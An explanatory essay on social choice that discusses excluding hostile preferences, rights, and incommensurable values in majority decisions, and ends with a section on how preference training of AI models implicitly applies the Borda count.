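Wishes to harm others are a well-known problem for utilitarians, who add up everyone's satisfaction. The philosopher R. M. Hare conceded that utilitarians would have to grant a Nazi's wish to be rid of Jews if it were strong enough to outweigh the victims' suffering, but he said no actual Nazi had such intense desires. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that weak desires can also outweigh the suffering if enough people have them. If each killer gains one unit of satisfaction and each victim loses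 a million, the killing increases total satisfaction once there are more than a million killers for every victim.

The majority standard has a worse problem, because it doesn't require a ratio anywhere near a million to one. If 51 people in a hundred have even a faint wish to kill the other 49, the killing meets the standard. Hare's reply therefore doesn't help someone who decides by majority.

Chang also points to more ordinary decisions, where racial prejudice could tip the balance towards segregation, or dislike of foreigners could tip it towards limits on immigration. Anyone who wants to keep hostile wishes from deciding such questions can either remove them from the count or restrict what a majority may do.

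### Removing antisocial wishes

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude envy and wishes to harm others from collective decisions. He was a utilitarian who believed in preference autonomy, the principle that only a person's own wants can ultimately determine what is good for that person. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he allows an adviser to correct wants that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotions. He also excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" even when they remain after this correction.

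Harsanyi justifies excluding hostile wishes by arguing that utilitarians care about other people's wishes out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige them to help him hurt another out of malice. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, Harsanyi writes, but "not with his whole personality". His other wishes, such as those for food, work and friendship, count as much as anybody's.

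Excluding hostile wishes overrides the people who hold them. If the haters are well informed and have thought carefully, preference autonomy gives no reason to ignore what they want. Harsanyi ignores it because it conflicts with goodwill, a standard that does not come from them. He can answer that goodwill was his reason for counting anyone's wishes. That is a good answer for Harsanyi, but Mises accepted people's ultimate ends for a different reason. He thought nobody could show them to be wrong, and this applies to hostile ends as well.

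Deciding which wishes to exclude is also hard. If the seven in the earlier example envy the three, Harsanyi's rule removes their dislike of the gap and X wins by 10 to 0. If they sincerely think the gap is unfair, Y may still win by 7 to 3. But Harsanyi lists resentment alongside envy, and Rawls used "resentment" for a response to injustice. Harsanyi acknowledged that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests. People who know that envy will not count also have a reason to describe it as something else.

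### Ignoring wishes about what other people get

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a different test, which counts only personal preferences, about what one gets or enjoys oneself, and excludes external preferences, about what others get. This test does not require an adviser to detect malice. Chang repeats Dworkin's example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant may support the exclusion because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one.

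Dworkin argued that including external preferences is a form of double counting. In an example similar to one of his, a town can build either a pool or a theatre. Four people want to swim, and five want to see plays. Two others would use neither building but want the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins 6 to 5 if all preferences count, but the theatre wins 5 to 4 if only personal preferences count. Dworkin thought it unfair for the playgoers to lose because other people think more highly of swimmers.

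The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring the two admirers counts them too little. Each has one vote, like everyone else, and it is counted once. Chang agrees that the complaint about double counting assumes what Dworkin needs to prove. Leaving out these two voters also seems to break the condition in May's theorem that a rule should treat all voters alike.

Dworkin later gave a better argument. A Nazi wants Jews to have less because he thinks their interests matter less, but a utilitarian counts everyone's interests equally. The utilitarian therefore cannot treat the Nazi's view as just another taste, because it contradicts the equality that the count depends on. Chang doesn't think counting the Nazi's wish would be strictly contradictory, since an adviser can reject a view and still count the people who hold it. But an adviser who counted the wish would be in the strange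 position of harming people to carry out a theory he believes is false.

This argument suits the majority standard better than Harsanyi's does, because the standard already counts everyone equally. An adviser who excludes a wish that redheads should count for nothing is applying the same value judgment. That judgment still doesn't come from the majority, but anyone who uses the standard has already accepted it. The argument is less useful against people who have no theory about redheads and just feel happier without them. Chang would exclude their wish too, because it conflicts with equal concern for everyone.

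Excluding all external preferences would also remove many wishes for other people's good. Parents in the American survey valued their children's health more than anything else, and people who chose as voters put great weight on compassion for the poor. Dworkin's test would remove both of these concerns and the belief that the gap between the seven and the three is unfair. X would then win 10 to 0 whether the seven were envious or had a serious complaint about injustice.

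Chang would count moral beliefs where they concern a person's own life. If someone recycles out of conviction, an adviser should count the satisfaction they get from it. The adviser should also count a person's wish not to come across pornography in the street, but not their wish that others not look at it in private. This sensibly protects people from interference, but it doesn't help much with taxes, which always affect what other people have.

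### Finding grounds in people's own wishes

The political theorist Robert Goodin invented the phrase "laundering preferences" for excluding some wishes before combining the rest. He hoped to justify this, as far as possible, by what people themselves want. Some of the seven, for example, may be ashamed of their envy and wish they did not feel it. An adviser who ignores their envy would be following these people's own considered view, much as the bank in the Philippines helped customers who did not trust themselves to save.

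People may also agree to a truce. I would like to stop my neighbour from practising his religion, and he would like to stop me from practising mine, but we would both rather have freedom than a constant struggle over whose religion wins. We can therefore agree to ignore both hostile wishes. Neither of us has to stop disapproving of the other's religion, and the agreement serves goals we both already have.

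These justifications stay closer to the majority standard than Harsanyi's or Dworkin's, because the adviser brings in fewer outside values. But they are weakest in the most dangerous cases. Someone who is proud of hating redheads doesn't want to lose the hatred, and a large majority gains little from a truce with a few people who can't threaten it. An adviser who says that the haters would agree to a truce if they were fair-minded is relying on fairness, which is itself an outside value.

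Goodin also uses Harsanyi's point about sympathy, which applies to the proud hater too. But it relies on the reason for counting preferences, and a hater who does not share that reason can still complain that the adviser has replaced his values with someone else's.

### Rights that no vote can override

Laundering changes which preferences are counted, whereas a right rules out certain decisions regardless of the count. If every person has a right not to be killed, the adviser can reject the plan to kill the redheads without investigating anybody's motives. This is a practical advantage, since it's much easier to tell whether a policy kills people than whether its supporters are envious or indignant. Dworkin defended rights partly because nobody can reliably remove external preferences from an actual vote, but a constitution can forbid the decisions that such preferences are most likely to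 produce.

But rights can be too broad. A right to keep all one's property would block policy Y no matter how the three got their money, and it would block most taxes. Rothbard accepts this, but many people who want to protect redheads do not. A narrower list of rights, covering life, bodily safety and equal treatment by the courts, would stop the killing and leave the ten people free to argue about the gap.

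Rights can also conflict with the unanimity principle. Sen showed this with a story about a prude, a libertine and one copy of a racy novel. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it herself than have it go unread.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
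|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Libertine reads it |
| Libertine | Prude reads it | Libertine reads it | Nobody reads it |

If the prude has a right to decide about his own reading, "nobody" beats "prude". If the libertine has the same right, "libertine" beats "nobody". But both prefer "prude" to "libertine", so by the unanimity principle "prude" beats "libertine". These rankings form a cycle because each cares about what the other reads.

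Chang's solution is to let people give up their rights by agreement. If the prude and the libertine both want the prude to read the novel, they can make a deal without violating anyone's rights. The redheads would keep their protection, because they would not agree to be killed.

The source of the rights is a harder question. A majority may support constitutional rights in a calm moment and want to violate them later in anger. An adviser who enforces those rights is then siding with one of the majority's own goals against another. But if most people have never wanted redheads to have rights, anyone who imposes those rights is using a standard that did not come from the majority. Rothbard would take that standard from his objective ethics, which he has not proved.

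### Do stable rules protect everybody?

The economist Leland Yeager thought utilitarians could defend rights without an objective ethics. In the Austrian Economics Newsletter's *An Interview with Leland B. Yeager* (1991), he calls Rothbard's claim that utilitarians must sacrifice minorities a "standard caricature". He follows John Stuart Mill, who argued in *Utilitarianism* that justice is a name for the rules that matter most to human happiness. Setting these rules aside to give a majority a thrill would damage something nearly everyone needs, including most of those who enjoy the thrill.

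Harsanyi's argument about promises, in the collection by Sen and Williams, helps to explain why. Breaking a single promise may do more good than harm. But if everyone knew that people were allowed to break promises whenever this was slightly better on the whole, nobody could make plans that relied on promises. Similarly, people who know that a majority is allowed to kill any group it dislikes have to worry about who will be next. They will hide their opinions, move their savings abroad and try to stay on good terms with whoever is powerful.

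An essay published by the Mises Institute also defends Mises along these lines, arguing that people should judge general rules by what they can expect beforehand. Stalin may have done better under tyranny than he would have in a free society, but he was lucky. Most people who sought such power could expect someone else to kill them before they gained it. If a rule let majorities kill a hated group making up 1 per cent of the population, and this happened five times in a lifetime to groups that nobody could predict, each person would have about a 5 per cent chance of being killed. Few people would accept that risk for the pleasure of seeing others die.

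This is a strong argument against giving majorities a general licence to kill, and it does not require anyone to care about redheads. But the majority could choose a narrower rule that lets it kill only redheads. If people trust one another to stop there, everyone with dark hair is safe. Yeager has to show that the killing would not stop there, or that it would make the killers cruel in other ways. Both have often happened, but Rothbard can stipulate that they don't happen in his example. *Rothbard on Utilitarianism* cites the philosopher Philippa Foot's remark that utilitarians faced with a counterexample immediately start talking about side effects.

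The reply also fails to persuade an impatient majority, which may prefer the killing now to a more secure society in thirty years. Even a patient majority may be unpersuaded if it knows that its own position is safe. The argument therefore best protects people whose enemies might one day be in the same danger, and gives the least protection to a small, easily recognised group that has been hated for centuries.

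David Gordon's *In Defense of Misesian Ethics* (The Mises Review, 2001) raises a further difficulty for Yeager, who wanted to build his ethics on the single value judgment that happiness is better than misery. Gordon replies that this judgment doesn't settle whose happiness matters. Someone who cares only about the happiness of people without red hair can accept it and still support killing redheads. Yeager therefore needs a second judgment, that redheads count too.

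Gordon also argues that people's willingness to give up rights to avoid a disaster doesn't prove that rights rest on happiness. A man might do a great deal to avoid losing all his money even if getting rich isn't his highest goal. Similarly, someone can admit that a right might have to yield in an extreme emergency and still believe that killing a redhead is wrong for a reason unrelated to its effects on everyone else. Most people who recoil from Rothbard's example probably think the killing is wrong because of what it does to the redheads.

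## Values that cannot be ranked against each other

Rothbard's remaining objection concerns voters who are neither impatient nor envious but care about something besides prosperity. Suppose a town of 100 adults must either dam its river for cheap electricity or keep the wetland that the dam would flood. Some residents may disagree about which plan is better, and the adviser can count how many favor each. A resident who wants both electricity and wildlife may knowingly give up one for the other, and the adviser can count that choice too. But some residents may be unable to say which plan is better, and then the adviser has no preference to count. People often call all three cases "conflicting values" without distinguishing them.

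### A country that chose to be poorer

Rothbard's best example of a knowing trade-off comes from William Rappard, writing in *On Freedom and Free Enterprise*, a 1956 collection of essays in Mises's honour. Farmers made up less than a fifth of the Swiss population, and their share was shrinking. Yet over several generations the country repeatedly protected its grain, dairy products and wine from foreign competition, often by referendum after long and outspoken campaigns. According to Rappard, the urban majority wanted to prevent, or at least slow, the complete industrialisation of Switzerland. He called this aim a "somewhat costly, but a sincerely professed national ideal". The majority did not expect protection to raise its income, and it had no wish to hurt foreign producers.

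Rappard drew a milder conclusion than Rothbard. He had wondered for years how Mises could refuse to judge people's ends and still condemn nearly everything governments did, and he decided that Mises had not contradicted himself. He thought the weak point was Mises's assumption that people put material welfare first. Mises had admitted that this was a question of fact, and Rappard thought the Swiss were a counterexample. He also cited the Bandung conference of 1955, where Asian and African governments condemned colonialism, as a sign that many people would rather have national freedom than individual wealth.

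Rappard relies on his own knowledge of Switzerland, not a survey of voters' motives, and some townspeople may have been thinking of food supplies in wartime. But even if he was right about all of them, the example is consistent with the majority standard. The voters preferred a more rural country to a richer one, so protection served the majority's goals. The example only weakens Mises's argument that the standard leads to laissez faire. An adviser could still usefully ask voters how much poorer they were prepared to be, since someone who accepts a loss of 2 per cent may refuse one of 20 per cent.

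### No common measure

The word "incommensurable", used for values that cannot be compared, comes from geometry. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, so the two lengths have no common measure. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), trace the word's modern use in ethics to a 1958 lecture by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who suggested that different kinds of liberty may clash as absolute values without a common measure.

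Two things can lack a common unit and still have a clear order, as the diagonal of a square is longer than its side. Someone may be sure that friendship matters more than money without being able to say how many times more. Mises would have accepted this, since he believed that values can be ranked but not measured. The majority standard runs into difficulty when the values cannot be ranked either.

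The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed in 1986 that two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than only one of them. His example is a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. A slightly better legal career would be better than the original legal career, but not necessarily better than the musical one.

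### The small-improvement argument

Raz's test rests on an argument that works as follows for Carla, a resident who can't decide about the river:

1. Carla judges that the dam is neither better nor worse than the wetland.
2. She judges that the dam with a payment of $50 a year to every household is better than the dam alone.
3. She judges that the dam with the payment is still not better than the wetland.
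4. If the dam and the wetland were equally good, anything better than the dam would also be better than the wetland. So they are not equally good.

Carla therefore differs from someone who is indifferent. A passenger who doesn't mind which of two buses she takes will choose the cheaper one as soon as the fares differ by a penny.

One objection is that either the wetland or the dam may really be better, and Carla just hasn't worked out which. The philosopher Ruth Chang (not the Chang who wrote *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*) answers this in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) with an example. Someone comparing a cup of coffee with a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. She is the authority on her own taste, so it is hard to believe that one of the original drinks tastes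 better to her without her knowing.

This reply is less convincing for rivers, since Carla may not know how much the wetland does to prevent floods. Chang's other example is closer to her case. A hiring committee studies everything two philosophers have written, asks experts around the world, and still concludes that neither has shown more talent. An adviser can likewise give Carla the facts and then ask her again. If her answers stay the same, she lacks a ranking, whatever the truth about dams and wetlands.

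### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Philosophers disagree about why some options remain unranked even when the facts are known. Raz thought such options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them is true. Chang thinks many of them are comparable, but by a relation other than better, worse or equal, which she calls being "on a par". John Broome and others think "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, and that the dam and the wetland are a borderline case.

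The small-improvement argument doesn't prove the incomparability reading. *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out that Carla would give the same answers if "better than" were merely vague. A man on the borderline of baldness stays there when he loses one more hair, and the dam may likewise stay on the borderline of "better than" when it comes with $50.

Chang's main argument for parity is also another objection to incomparability. Suppose Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative. Suppose also that a terrible sculptor, Talentlessi, is plainly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. We then improve Talentlessi in small steps, each in one respect, until he is just like Michelangelo. Chang finds it incredible that any one of these steps could make him incomparable with Mozart. If none does, Mozart and Michelangelo are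 comparable, and there must be a fourth way for two things to compare.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that Chang's argument looks like the old puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy it, yet someone who keeps going ends up with a single grain. If "comparable" is vague, Chang's argument probably goes wrong in the same way. If it is precise, there is a sharp point at which comparability stops, and someone who believes in incomparability has no reason to grant that small steps never cross it. Chang concedes that small steps do cross it under some rules. Under the unanimity principle, for example, an outcome that gives two people 10 and 9 cannot be ranked against one that gives them 9 and 10, but raising the first person's 9 to 10 in the second outcome makes that outcome better.

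The vagueness reading has the advantage of needing no new relation, since everybody accepts that some words are vague. Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on his argument and sets out a model in which both exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that Broome relies on a principle about comparisons to which critics have found many counterexamples. Chang objects to the vagueness reading because people can settle a borderline case of baldness by decree. If a barber decides to charge a nearly bald man the bald man's price, no question remains about whether the man is bald. If the town council decreed that the dam was better, residents would feel that the real question was still open, though this may only be because more depends on a dam than on a haircut.

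None of these readings has won, but they give an adviser different things to say:

| Reading | What holds between dam and wetland | What the adviser can say |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Find out more |
| Incomparability | No comparison is true | Comparing the plans will not justify either |
| Parity | They compare, but neither is better and they are not equal | Either choice is reasonable |
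| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which relation holds | Choose a sharper standard and say that it is a choice |

Amartya Sen would be less worried by incomparability than Chang is. He thinks a choice is justified if no available option is better, so choosing either the dam or the wetland would be justified. Chang thinks a choice is justified only if some comparison between the options supports it.

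### People who refuse to compare, and people who fail to

Some people won't compare two things because they think comparing them is wrong. Raz imagines someone who is offered money to leave their spouse for a month. Many would be indignant, and Raz thinks the indignation is part of what companionship is, and that a person who weighs companionship against cash shows they are not capable of that kind of relationship. Residents who refuse to say how much money would make up for the wetland may feel similarly about the place where they grew up.

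Someone who refuses to trade one value for another may still rank them. A resident who says that no payment could make up for losing the wetland may simply prefer it to any dam on offer. An adviser can check by asking which plan the resident would choose if nobody offered money. The adviser should count a resident who chooses the wetland without hesitation as an opponent of the dam.

Regret also doesn't show that someone is unable to rank two options. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that people miss what they gave up whenever the thing they chose can't replace it. For example, a resident may vote for the dam without hesitation and still regret losing the herons.

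Inconsistent trade-offs between values are easier to find in experiments. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a 1988 study by Amos Tversky and colleagues, in which each of two options did better on one of two criteria. Of the 104 people who chose directly, 48 per cent picked the first option. In a "matching" task, another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two options equally good. Their figures implied a preference for the first option in only 12 per cent of cases.

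If people traded the criteria off at a settled rate, the two methods should have given about the same result. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. It doesn't prove that any particular person lacked a ranking, because people may give more weight to the more important criterion when they choose and weigh the two more evenly when they fill in numbers. But it leaves an adviser with two answers and no obvious reason to prefer either.

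People rank options completely and consistently less often than economic models assume, even when the options are all of one kind. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants made 75 decisions involving seven lotteries. About 26 per cent acted throughout as if they had one stable ranking of all seven, though one careless answer was enough to fail this test. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment on uncertain prospects in which gaps in people's preferences appeared together with circular preferences. People who hesitate over some comparisons may therefore also be inconsistent in the ones they do make.

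Researchers have also looked for ways to tell indifference from an inability to rank. In the design of *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), participants may pick several items from each menu. The experimenters later draw one menu at random and let the participant choose from it again. Participants lose part of a cash payment if they now choose an item they hadn't picked. A participant with two equal favourites therefore has a reason to pick both and leave out the rest. An adviser who can't afford such an experiment can ask people like Carla whether the extra $50 would settle their choice.

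### Counting people who have no ranking

Suppose the adviser has done all this and finds that, of the 100 residents, 25 prefer the wetland, 15 prefer the dam, and 60 can't rank the two, even when the dam comes with $50 a year. The majority standard's recommendation then depends on how the adviser treats those 60.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count only people who rank the plans | The wetland wins by 25 to 15 |
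| Require more than half of all residents | No verdict |
| Accept any plan if more than half of residents think nothing on offer is better | Both pass, the wetland with 85 and the dam with 75 |
| Build the dam unless more than half object | The dam goes ahead with 25 objections |

When everybody has a ranking and nobody is indifferent, the side with more supporters always has more than half of all the people. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The incomplete case* (2009) shows that these two kinds of majority are no longer equivalent once rankings are missing. It therefore describes each pair of options by two numbers. The turnout is the share of people who rank the pair, here 40 per cent, and the margin is the difference between the sides, here 10 percentage points. An adviser who reports that the wetland leads by 10 points should also report the turnout. The rule in the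 table that lets both plans pass comes from *Let's Agree to Agree* (2022), which calls such options "majority undominated".

Recording the 60 as indifferent would be a serious mistake. If they were indifferent, the offer of $50 would lead them all to choose the improved dam, which would beat the wetland by 75 to 25. Since they cannot rank the plans, the offer changes none of their minds, and the wetland still leads among those who can. An adviser can't predict which result to expect from a questionnaire with a single box for "no preference", because people who are indifferent and people who cannot rank the plans would both tick it.

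The same problem arises when voters leave options blank on a ballot. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) explains that voting theorists often treat blank options as tied at the bottom, but that one can also treat each as impossible to compare with any other option. Suppose the town adds a solar farm to the list. Thirty people write down only the solar farm, and twenty rank the dam above it. If blank options are tied at the bottom, the solar farm beats the dam by 30 to 20. If they are impossible to compare, the dam wins by 20 to 0 because the thirty ballots contain no comparisons.

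Incomplete preferences, where a person can't rank some options against others, weaken the unanimity principle even more, because someone who can't compare a change with what they have can't confirm that it leaves them no worse off. Economists call an arrangement "Pareto optimal" if no available change would pass the unanimity test. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, shows that with incomplete preferences a vast range of arrangements can be optimal in this sense, and sometimes all of them. If a factory starts to pollute a little, an arrangement that was optimal will often still count as optimal.

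### What every reasonable weighting supports

The town still has to choose a plan for its river. Sen recommended accepting a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves the others unranked. To build one, an adviser scores each plan on each value, then tries every weighting that reasonable people might defend.

| Plan | Electricity | Nature |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | 8 | 2 |
| Wetland | 3 | 8 |
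| Solar farm | 6 | 7 |

If *w* is the weight on electricity, a plan's total is *w* × electricity + (1 − *w*) × nature. The dam beats the wetland when *w* is above 6/11, or about 0.545. If residents agree only that *w* should be between 0.4 and 0.7, the dam and the wetland stay unranked. Raising the dam's electricity score to 8.1 lowers the threshold to 0.541, which is still within that range, so a small improvement leaves the two unranked, as Carla said. But the solar farm beats the wetland at any weight above 0.25 and the dam at any weight below about 0.71, so it wins at every weight the residents consider reasonable.

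This method assumes that people can agree on the scores and on the range of weights. Someone who wants to block the solar farm only has to get the range widened to 0.75, where the dam scores 6.5 and the solar farm 6.25. The method gives fewer verdicts as the adviser accepts more extreme views as reasonable.

Mandler uses the same idea to share out goods among people. His planner prefers one allocation to another only if it is better under every admissible way of weighing the different kinds of goods. This can leave a single best allocation, because a planner can give school places to the children who gain most from them, and hospital beds to the patients who gain most, without deciding how many school places are worth a bed. The result requires that the benefits of schooling don't depend on hospital care, and that each extra unit helps a person less than the one before. It also requires comparing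 one person's gain with another's, which Mises thought impossible. The result doesn't help with the river, where the town has to decide how much of each good to have.

### Weights, and how courts balance values

The town council could instead pick a weight and publish it. At *w* = 0.6, the solar farm scores 6.4, the dam 5.6 and the wetland 5. Residents can then see what decided the outcome and recalculate with their own weight. But a councillor who wants the dam, and has kept the solar farm off the list, can pick any weight above 0.55 to make the dam win and justify that weight afterwards.

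The legal scholar Bruce Chapman (2010), in *Preference, Pluralism, and Proportionality*, objects to adding up scores for different values at all. His example is a city that regulates election signs. The signs are ugly, but they express political opinions, and small ones give every voter a cheap way to take part. Adding points for beauty, free speech and equality treats all three as portions of some larger good, and Chapman doubts that such a good exists.

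Chapman thinks courts have a better method. Canada's Supreme Court has tested laws that restrict constitutional rights for "proportionality" since R. v. Oakes in 1986. He compares this with draining two barrels of water. If one loses 30 per cent and the other 50 per cent, we know which lost the larger share without knowing which lost more water. A judge can likewise ask how far each possible decision realises each value, on a scale from the worst outcome for that value to the best. Chapman would then multiply these shares, as in the Nash product, so nobody has to say how much free speech is worth a given amount of beauty.

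Chapman admits that a decision can have a high product even though it nearly sacrifices one value, a result most lawyers would call disproportionate. Choosing the ends of the scales is also harder than he suggests. His example scores three options on three values. The first option scores 6, 10 and 2, the second 1, 10 and 9, and the third 8, 4 and 3. If these options set the ends of the scales, the first value runs from 1 to 8, and a score of 6 lies about 71 per cent of the way up. But each option comes last on one of the values, so each gets a zero there and all three products are zero. Chapman expects real options to lie between the extremes. Somebody then has to decide what the worst possible outcome for free speech would be, and the answer can change which option wins.

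He also defends letting the order of arguments affect a court's decision. In the budget example, a chair could get the result he wanted by choosing which packages to vote on first. In a trial, the parties themselves make the claims and replies that rule options out, so the result reflects what they chose to argue. This is a fair point about lawsuits between two sides with good lawyers, but it is weaker for people who are not in court, such as the residents who never made up their minds.

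### Minimum levels, turns and lots

A town that doesn't trust weights can set a minimum for each value. If every plan must score at least 5 on both electricity and nature, only the solar farm qualifies. This method requires no exchange rate between the two values, but it treats a score of 4.9 as no better than 0, and it doesn't settle the choice if several plans qualify or none does. The minimums are also easy to rig, even when they are equal. Setting both at 3, for example, excludes the dam but not the wetland.

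Taking turns works if similar decisions keep coming up. A region with several rivers can dam one and protect the next, which also gives something to a minority that would otherwise lose every vote. The method depends on the stakes being roughly equal each time and on a later round being able to make up for a loss in an earlier one. Protecting the second river doesn't help a species that lives only in the first. Whoever sets the order can also claim the most valuable river and leave the other side one of little value.

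A lottery needs only a list of options, none of which is worse than another, so people can manipulate the outcome by changing the list. If the dam's supporters submit two nearly identical designs, an equal lottery over the two dams and the wetland gives them a two-thirds chance of getting a dam.

Lotteries also raise a puzzle, which the philosopher Caspar Hare described in 2010. Suppose the town can choose between two ways of tossing a coin, one of which includes a small playground as a bonus.

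| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Dam and playground | Wetland and playground |
| Second lottery | Wetland | Dam |

The first lottery seems better, because it is certain to bring a playground. Yet however the coin lands, the town can't rank the first lottery's prize above the second's. If it lands heads, for example, the first lottery brings the dam and a playground while the second brings the wetland, and the playground is too small an improvement to rank the dam above the wetland. Someone who considers each lottery's possible prizes together therefore has a reason to prefer the first, but someone who compares the two prizes for heads and then the two for tails does not.

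### A chain of choices that leaves everyone worse off

If people may choose either of two options they cannot rank, a series of individually reasonable choices can leave them all worse off. Suppose the town has approved the dam, and its rule is that any change goes ahead unless more than half the residents object. A contractor proposes keeping the wetland instead. Only 15 people object, so the change passes. A year later he proposes the same dam again, but at an extra cost of $50 per household. The 25 who prefer the wetland object, but the 60 still can't rank the two options, so the change passes. The town now has a dam that all 100 residents consider worse than the one it gave up.

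Counting only the people who rank the plans would have stopped the second change, by 25 to 15. Requiring support from more than half of all residents would have stopped both changes, but it would also have kept the town on whatever plan it started with. The rule for counting residents who don't rank the plans therefore also determines how easily somebody can exploit the town.

Broome suggests a solution that doesn't depend on the voting rule. Someone who chooses the wetland over the dam has also chosen it over any worse dam, such as a more expensive one, so they cannot accept the worse dam later without going back on their first decision. A town can apply this by keeping a record of rejected plans and never adopting one that residents agree is worse than a plan they have already rejected. But the town needs to be able to reconsider openly when circumstances change. If the price of electricity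 has doubled, for example, even the more expensive dam may be better than keeping the wetland.

Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can resolve the choice by committing to one of them, which creates a reason to stick with it. A woman who commits to music has a new reason to turn down the next legal job. A town could similarly decide to be a place that looks after its river, and judge later proposals by that commitment.

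A person can make a commitment for herself, but someone has to make one on a town's behalf. The 60 undecided residents may be glad to have the matter settled, but the commitment overrides the ranking of the 15 who want the dam. A mayor could also announce that the town has "always been green" based on just 25 supporters. An adviser who uses the majority standard should therefore ask residents whether they want the commitment, and tell them what they would give up by making it. The 60 may well have a view on that, even though they had none on the dam.

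## Whose values an automated decision-maker should serve

An AI assistant with millions of users can't please all of them, because almost any answer to a contested question suits some better than others. Its developer has usually shaped those answers by combining many people's judgments, but seldom calls this a vote.

### How preference training works

A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous amount of writing. That makes it fluent but doesn't teach it which answers people want, so developers add preference training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual steps:

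1. The developer collects prompts, such as questions and requests, and has the model write several answers to each.
2. People known as raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to give every answer a single score that predicts the raters' choices.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

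The scores in the third step usually follow a formula from 1952 that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry devised for paired comparisons. If answers *y* and *z* have scores *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*), the chance that a rater prefers *y* is

*P*(*y* over *z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))

When two options have equal scores, a rater has a 50 per cent chance of choosing either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

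The formula makes sense if all raters agree on what a good answer is and sometimes make mistakes. If they want different things, no single set of scores describes them all, but the reward model still gives each answer one number. It therefore turns many people's conflicting choices into one ranking, as a voting rule does.

### The voting rule inside the score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this rule is the Borda count, which awards points by rank. They were studying "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Under these assumptions, the learned scores rank the answers as the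 Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 article by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to a medical question. Answer A is frank, B is cautious and C refuses to help.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A | B | C |
| 45 | B | C | A |

A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so it is the majority's choice. But if each rater gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it, B scores 145, A 110 and C 45. Preference training would therefore favour B.

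The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. According to these scores, 63 per cent of raters would prefer B to A, but only 45 per cent do. B's score is high because every rater prefers it to C.

B may still be a sensible choice, because nobody ranks it last, while 45 raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability, and that its critics think it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes more generally that every such training method contains a collective decision rule, so none is neutral between values.

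Small technical decisions can change which answer a model learns to give. Before training, many developers replace the raters' split votes on each pair with the majority's choice, a step they may think of as tidying up the data. The rule then counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. This changes the winner to A, which has two wins, while B has one and C has none.

The result also depends on which answers are compared. If nobody had included the refusal, A would have won. Adding more refusals with slightly different wording would help B, because each is another opponent that B always beats. Near-copies are common because the language model writes the answers itself. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

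Raters can also manipulate the result. If the 55 who want the frank answer (A) pretend to prefer a refusal (C) to the cautious answer (B), A still has 110 points, but C rises to 100 and B falls to 90, so A wins.

Real reward models don't meet the conditions of the proof. They learn from a limited number of comparisons and have to score answers that no rater has seen, so changing one answer's score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Luise Ge and others for reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Even if every rater prefers one answer to another, such a model may give the second a higher score. The Borda count would never do this, so preference training can perform worse than the voting rule it resembles.

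### Raters with different stakes

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate hidden context with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This saves most users a little time, but some poorer students may never learn that they could afford to go.

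Like the vote between the valley and the hill, this training ignores how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

If each rater makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care either way can look the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these populations apart, under certain assumptions about how people choose. Roughly, people with strong views choose the same side both times, while people who don't care switch about half the time.

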